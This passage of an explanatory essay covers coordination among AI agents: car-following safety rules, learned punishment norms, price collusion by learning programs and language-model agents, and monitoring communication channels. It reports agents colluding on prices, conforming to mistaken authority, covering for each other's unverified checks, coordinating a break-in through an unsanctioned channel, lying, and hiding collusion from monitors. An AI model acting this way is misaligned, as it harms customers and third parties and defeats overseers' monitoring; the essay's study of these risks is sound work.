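or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car. The response time is ρ, and *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during it. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and the formula assumes that the front car never brakes harder than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car needs to stop.

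Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. The minimum gap is just long enough for the rear car to stop without a collision, even if the driver in front brakes suddenly to cause one, as long as he doesn't brake harder than *B* or reverse. The rule works without any message from him or trust in him.

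The guarantee is only as good as its assumptions, as changing one number at a time shows.

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 m |
| The rear car responds in 0.2 seconds | 31.1 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m |

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the formula assumed 8, a rear car that kept the minimum distance could be 5 metres short. Assuming the worst case avoids this but leaves gaps too large for normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values so that all drivers can rely on the same assumptions. Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) likewise treats the rules as guarantees that hold only if their assumptions do.

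RSS guarantees that a car following it will never cause a crash, but the car can still be in one. A car with others on every side can't stop one of them from swerving into it, and the only way to rule that out is to stay parked. If every car followed RSS and its assumptions held, there would be no collisions. One hostile driver makes collisions possible, but RSS identifies that driver as the cause.

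RSS also leaves the bully's incentive in place. A car following RSS gives up its right of way to anyone who takes it, so its *y* is close to 1 and the bully can push in at every junction with little risk. On the motorway, he can keep cutting into the gap that the formula tells the car to leave. Establishing who was at fault deters him only if someone acts on the finding.

### Learning what to punish

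Punishment, which turns a convention into a norm, can deter a bully, who gains 1 each time a driver with priority lets him through. If the others catch him a share *s* of the time and impose a loss *F*, he loses more than he gains on average when *s* × *F* is greater than 1. If they catch him one time in 20, the penalty has to be more than 20. The group would have to exclude an agent that is indifferent to penalties.

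Agents in a group without a designer also have to learn which behaviour to punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let every agent see every punishment in its group, while each otherwise learned from its own experience. Each agent learned from these punishments to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and had a built-in motive to punish what the group punished. Groups of these agents developed norms, some of which helped them work together.

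Even a pointless rule can help a group learn enforcement. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained agents to forage for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison acted only after a delay, so agents struggled to connect it with the berry. When eating the poisonous berry was taboo and others punished it immediately, the agents learned to avoid the berry.

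The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and obey the taboos. They also did better in the middle stages of training, even though they were punished for eating good food. One likely reason is that the second taboo gave them more practice at punishing violations. The later version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), calls such rules spurious. Since the benefit came midway through training, it doesn't suggest that pointless rules would help agents that already enforce useful ones well.

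Allowing agents to punish one another may not help. In one of Bin Tareaf's games, four language-model agents each received 20 points in each of ten rounds and chose how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool returned 0.4 points to each agent, so the group gained from contributions but each agent did best by keeping its points. In human experiments, people contribute more if they can pay to fine one another. When the agents had the same option, final contributions fell in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, in one case by 53% of the 20 points. Models that spent more on fines tended to have larger drops in contributions, and two models that never fined anyone contributed the same as before.

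### What enforcement depends on

A fine may fail because the agent that receives it can't tell what it was for. *Punish and Voice*, a study of people in a similar game, reports that punishment improves cooperation more when people also send messages about what others ought to do. This supports the objection that enforcement brings back the communication channel that conventions were supposed to make unnecessary.

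Punishment also requires agents to identify an offender and remember what it did. A driver can refuse on the spot to let a bully in, but to penalise him later she must recognise him, and to warn others she needs a way to reach them. In the naming games, agents met anonymously, so they could not have singled out a committed agent even if they had been able to punish it. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents relied on a public view of every punishment, which works much like a broadcast. A misaligned agent could mislead the others by punishing good behaviour, much as it could by sending false messages. Two cars can keep to the right without identifying each other, remembering past encounters or communicating, but without those abilities they can't enforce the rule against a third car that breaks it.

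A more serious objection is that enforcement protects whatever norm the group already has, including a harmful one. The berry experiment shows that agents will enforce a rule that does them no good. If most of a group punished drivers who stop for pedestrians, an agent that learns what to punish from the group would learn to punish them too. Larger groups may not be safer. In tests with 20 to 500 language-model agents, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got larger.

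Enforcement could also help a committed minority once its convention has taken over, because the agents it converted would begin to punish anyone who returned to the old one. The majority can't change the RSS following distance in this way, because a car calculates it from speeds, braking limits and its own response time. But designers can write such rules only for harms they can define in advance, and many conventions that agents settle on, such as who gives way at a merge, have no formula to check them against.

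## When agents coordinate on something harmful

Two cars that crash at a crossing have failed to coordinate, but successful coordination can also cause harm, as when two shops keep their prices high and their customers pay more. Stopping the shops from talking to each other works only if their coordination depends on messages. Researchers have studied pricing more than any other case of harmful coordination.

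### Undercutting once and undercutting every day

Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs each of them $10. Each day, a hundred customers buy from the cheaper shop if it charges $20 or less, and they split evenly if the prices are equal. Economists call this a Bertrand game.

| A's price | B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $20.00 | $500 | $500 |
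| $19.99 | $20.00 | $999 | $0 |
| $19.99 | $19.98 | $0 | $998 |
| $10.00 | $10.00 | $0 | $0 |

If the shops compete only once, a shared price of $20 isn't stable, because either shop can almost double its profit by charging a cent less. The same is true at $19.99 and at every price below it, until the price is within a cent or two of cost.

When the shops compete every day, undercutting can earn a shop less than holding its price. Suppose each shop charges $20 until the other undercuts it, and then charges $10 for good. A shop that undercuts earns $999 on the first day instead of $500, but nothing after that. If the chance that the shops will still be competing the next day is always *p*, a shop that holds its price expects to earn 500 / (1 − *p*) dollars in total, which is more than $999 whenever *p* is above about one-half. The threat of a price war works like the punishments that deter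 a bully at a crossing, except that it protects a norm that harms customers. The shops can keep prices high without exchanging messages, but only if they have the same idea of which price to hold.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple learning programs can reach high prices by themselves. Each program set one firm's price, choosing from 15 options. It kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price, given what both firms had charged last time. It filled in the table by trial and error, a method called Q-learning, and experimented less over time. The programs exchanged no messages and weren't instructed to cooperate. The firms' products differed slightly, so undercutting didn't win every customer.

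On a scale where 0% is the profit from competition and 100% is the profit from acting as a monopoly, two programs reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other typically cut its own price by about 13% in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's total profit in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory or were set to maximize only immediate profit, most of the extra profit disappeared. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

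### Punishment or habit

Later work has confirmed the high prices but disputed the explanation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, then tested them with learning switched off. As in the original study, a one-period price cut usually wasn't profitable. But forcing a program to raise its price led its rival to make the same kind of cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 89% of pairs, the programs ended up at the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. A return to high prices after a price cut is therefore weak evidence of punishment.

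The researchers also calculated the most profitable way for each program to deviate from its usual prices, given how its partner would react. This deviation would have raised profits by 17.5% on average, or by 10.4% in a small check with longer training. The programs didn't find it because they had stopped experimenting. Calvano and colleagues had one argument against a purely mechanical explanation. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut prices further before their prices recovered. That pattern looks like a price war, but it doesn't show that the threat of one keeps prices high.

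According to the newer account, the programs have a convention but not a norm, and the convention is specific to the pair that trained together. Prices were 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level with the original partners, but only 13% of the way when the researchers swapped in partners from other training runs. The same mismatch that makes separately trained cars crash lowers prices for customers here, but this benefit may not last. When Calvano and colleagues swapped partners and let the programs keep learning, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, but most of it returned in less than a tenth of the original training time.

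Researchers also disagree about how well these simulations apply to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews work in which programs that experimented enough did not collude, and finds little evidence that real sellers use Q-learning. Slow learning is another problem. At German petrol stations, where prices change about once an hour, a million rounds of learning would take 114 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that a more advanced type of algorithm learned much faster, though it colluded only in some runs.

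The German stations also provide some of the best evidence from a real market. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a study in which pricing software raised profit margins only where a station had local competitors. This pattern is consistent with collusion, although the study's data couldn't show how the software learned. Pricing software can also lower prices. Fisher (2025), an antitrust lawyer, describes evidence that it can make rents fall faster in a downturn, and a theory that better forecasts could tempt firms to cheat on a cartel.

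### Language models with and without a private channel

Language models can coordinate on prices without this long training. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one pointed out in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margin, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

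Closing the channel therefore didn't end the coordination, but it may still have lowered prices. Sellers with identical costs would also match one another's prices if they were competing hard, and Anthropic doesn't say how far the matched prices were above the wholesale price.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, measured profits when agents could not message each other. In each market, four language-model agents sold in a version of Calvano's market for 200 rounds, seeing only recent prices and their own sales and profits. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, set to reason as little as possible. Markets of four Claude agents made 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets made none, because their prices drifted so high that too many customers stopped buying.

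On average, markets that mixed models were about as collusive as markets with a single model, though those with one agent from each company were less collusive. Language models can thus collude with partners from other companies, whereas Q-learning programs largely fail to collude with partners trained in a separate run of the same method. Two GPT agents out of four were enough to stop any market from settling, much as a committed minority can unsettle a convention. Gemini usually set a high price and the others charged a few cents less. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with a larger model setting the high price and a smaller one following.

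*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) directly compares sellers with and without messages. Five sellers and five buyers, all run by GPT-4.1, traded for 30 rounds in a market where the competitive price was $90.

| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can't send messages | $87.71 | $86.18–89.69 |
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 | $88.06–92.87 |
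| Messages, with a monitor | $86.24 | $85.15–87.30 |
| Messages, with pressure for profit | $96.26 | $95.84–96.60 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $95.65–96.55 |

The average price was $2.81 higher when sellers could message each other, but the intervals overlap, so the effect is uncertain. The effect of adding a monitor that read the messages is clearer. When sellers knew they could lose their licences for colluding, prices were about as low as with no message channel. But the monitor made almost no difference when a note from management threatened to shut down sellers with low margins.

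### Collusion and conformity in small groups

Groups of language models can also settle on a wrong answer when none of them gains from it. In March 2026, Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested both kinds of failure in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*.

| Test | Condition | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers set prices for ten rounds | Basic instructions | 1 of 5 |
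| | Advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| | The same advice and a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |
| Ten agents check a false news story | Seven use popular sources, three use expert ones | 6 of 10 |
| Five agents plan a medical treatment | No mention of seniority | 0 of 10 |
| | Two agents learn that a mistaken colleague is highly experienced | 10 of 10 |

Huang and colleagues counted a pricing run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more, against a cost of 10. They call this tacit collusion, but the sellers could message one another every round, so the test doesn't show what sellers would do without messages. With five runs per condition, the differences between conditions could also be due to chance.

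Huang and colleagues suggest that, in the news test, the agent giving the final verdict followed a mistaken majority. Their figures don't fit this well, because in four of the six cases where the verdict was wrong, the agents had judged the story fake more often than true. A second test supports their explanation better. A moderator that initially favoured the right repair for a faulty phone switched to the wrong one in all four runs when most of the other agents were analysts, whose evidence pointed towards that repair.

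The medical test gives the clearest result. One agent recommended the correct treatment, and the next, playing a senior clinician, recommended a wrong one. The last two agents always rejected the wrong plan unless their instructions stressed the clinician's experience. In that case they always accepted it, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can be mistaken. The error spread through the channel the agents were supposed to use, so a search for secret messages would have missed it.

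### Agreement and parallel conduct

Competition law generally treats collusion as an agreement between firms. *Learning to Charge More* explains that prices above the competitive level are therefore usually lawful if firms reach them without communicating, which lawyers call parallel conduct. In the US case of Topkins, by contrast, people selling posters on Amazon agreed on prices and wrote code to carry out the agreement. The software made no difference to the offence, because the sellers had already agreed.

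The law makes this distinction for practical reasons. A court can order firms not to discuss prices, but it can't sensibly order them to ignore prices that everyone can see, since cutting a price to match a rival is ordinary competition. Calvano and colleagues add that authorities have tolerated parallel conduct partly because those authorities think it is very hard for people to collude without an agreement.

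Learning programs weaken that last reason. The programs in Calvano's market left "no trace whatever of concerted action", and Lee's agents would leave none either. In Anthropic's experiment, agents left evidence of an agreement when they set minimum prices together in writing, but only parallel prices when they matched public listings. Removing the channel could therefore turn conduct that is probably unlawful into conduct that is probably lawful, even if customers paid the same. Even with a written agreement, the law must decide who is liable when no human intended to collude.

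Regulators could instead test the software. Calvano and colleagues point out that a court can demand a pricing program and run it in a simulated market, which it can't do with a human manager. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed looking for strategies that reward high prices and punish undercutting. But if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, some programs can keep prices high without such a strategy, and those programs would pass the test. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) treats collusion as only one possible cause of high algorithmic prices. A rule about prices would apply with or without collusion, but regulators would have to work out what the competitive price should be.

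### Watching the channel or closing it

An open channel leaves a record that others can read, and in the auctions, adding a monitor lowered prices when nobody was pressuring the sellers to make a profit. But monitoring works only on channels that someone knows about. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anderson also warns that if agents gain by colluding, training them against a monitor may teach them to hide the collusion better.

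Closing a communication channel also removes its benefits. Agents with conflicting tasks made their truces through written notes, and a car hidden from others can't warn them without sending a message. The same tension arises in training. Anderson argues that training agents to cooperate may make them collude more readily, and that training them to resist exploitation may lead to more conflicts. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie and form cartels in a simulated vending business. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model.

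A communication channel that is too narrow can cause collusion. In Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), two agents checked each other's work on code. The rules let an agent accept its partner's verdict only after reading the complete log of the partner's checks. The logs ran to thousands of characters, but each message could hold only 200. The agents earned points for correct verdicts, and pairs learned to break the rule by accepting each other's summaries instead of full logs.

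The agents' habit of accepting each other's unverified work was hard to stop. After they learned that the reward had ended, pairs still did this in 56% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model. When the reward continued and a newcomer from another company replaced one agent, the pair was colluding again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit, and so did widening the channel enough to carry complete logs. With complete logs, agents accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

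Widening the channel worked because the agents had been breaking a rule that they couldn't follow. Sellers collude because it raises their profits, and a wider channel would not remove that incentive. Limiting what their messages can contain may be better. A reservation request at Dresner and Stone's junction has fields for a car's size, speed and route, but none for proposing a minimum price. Agents could still hide a proposal in the numbers they are allowed to send, but a monitor could compare those numbers with how the cars move.
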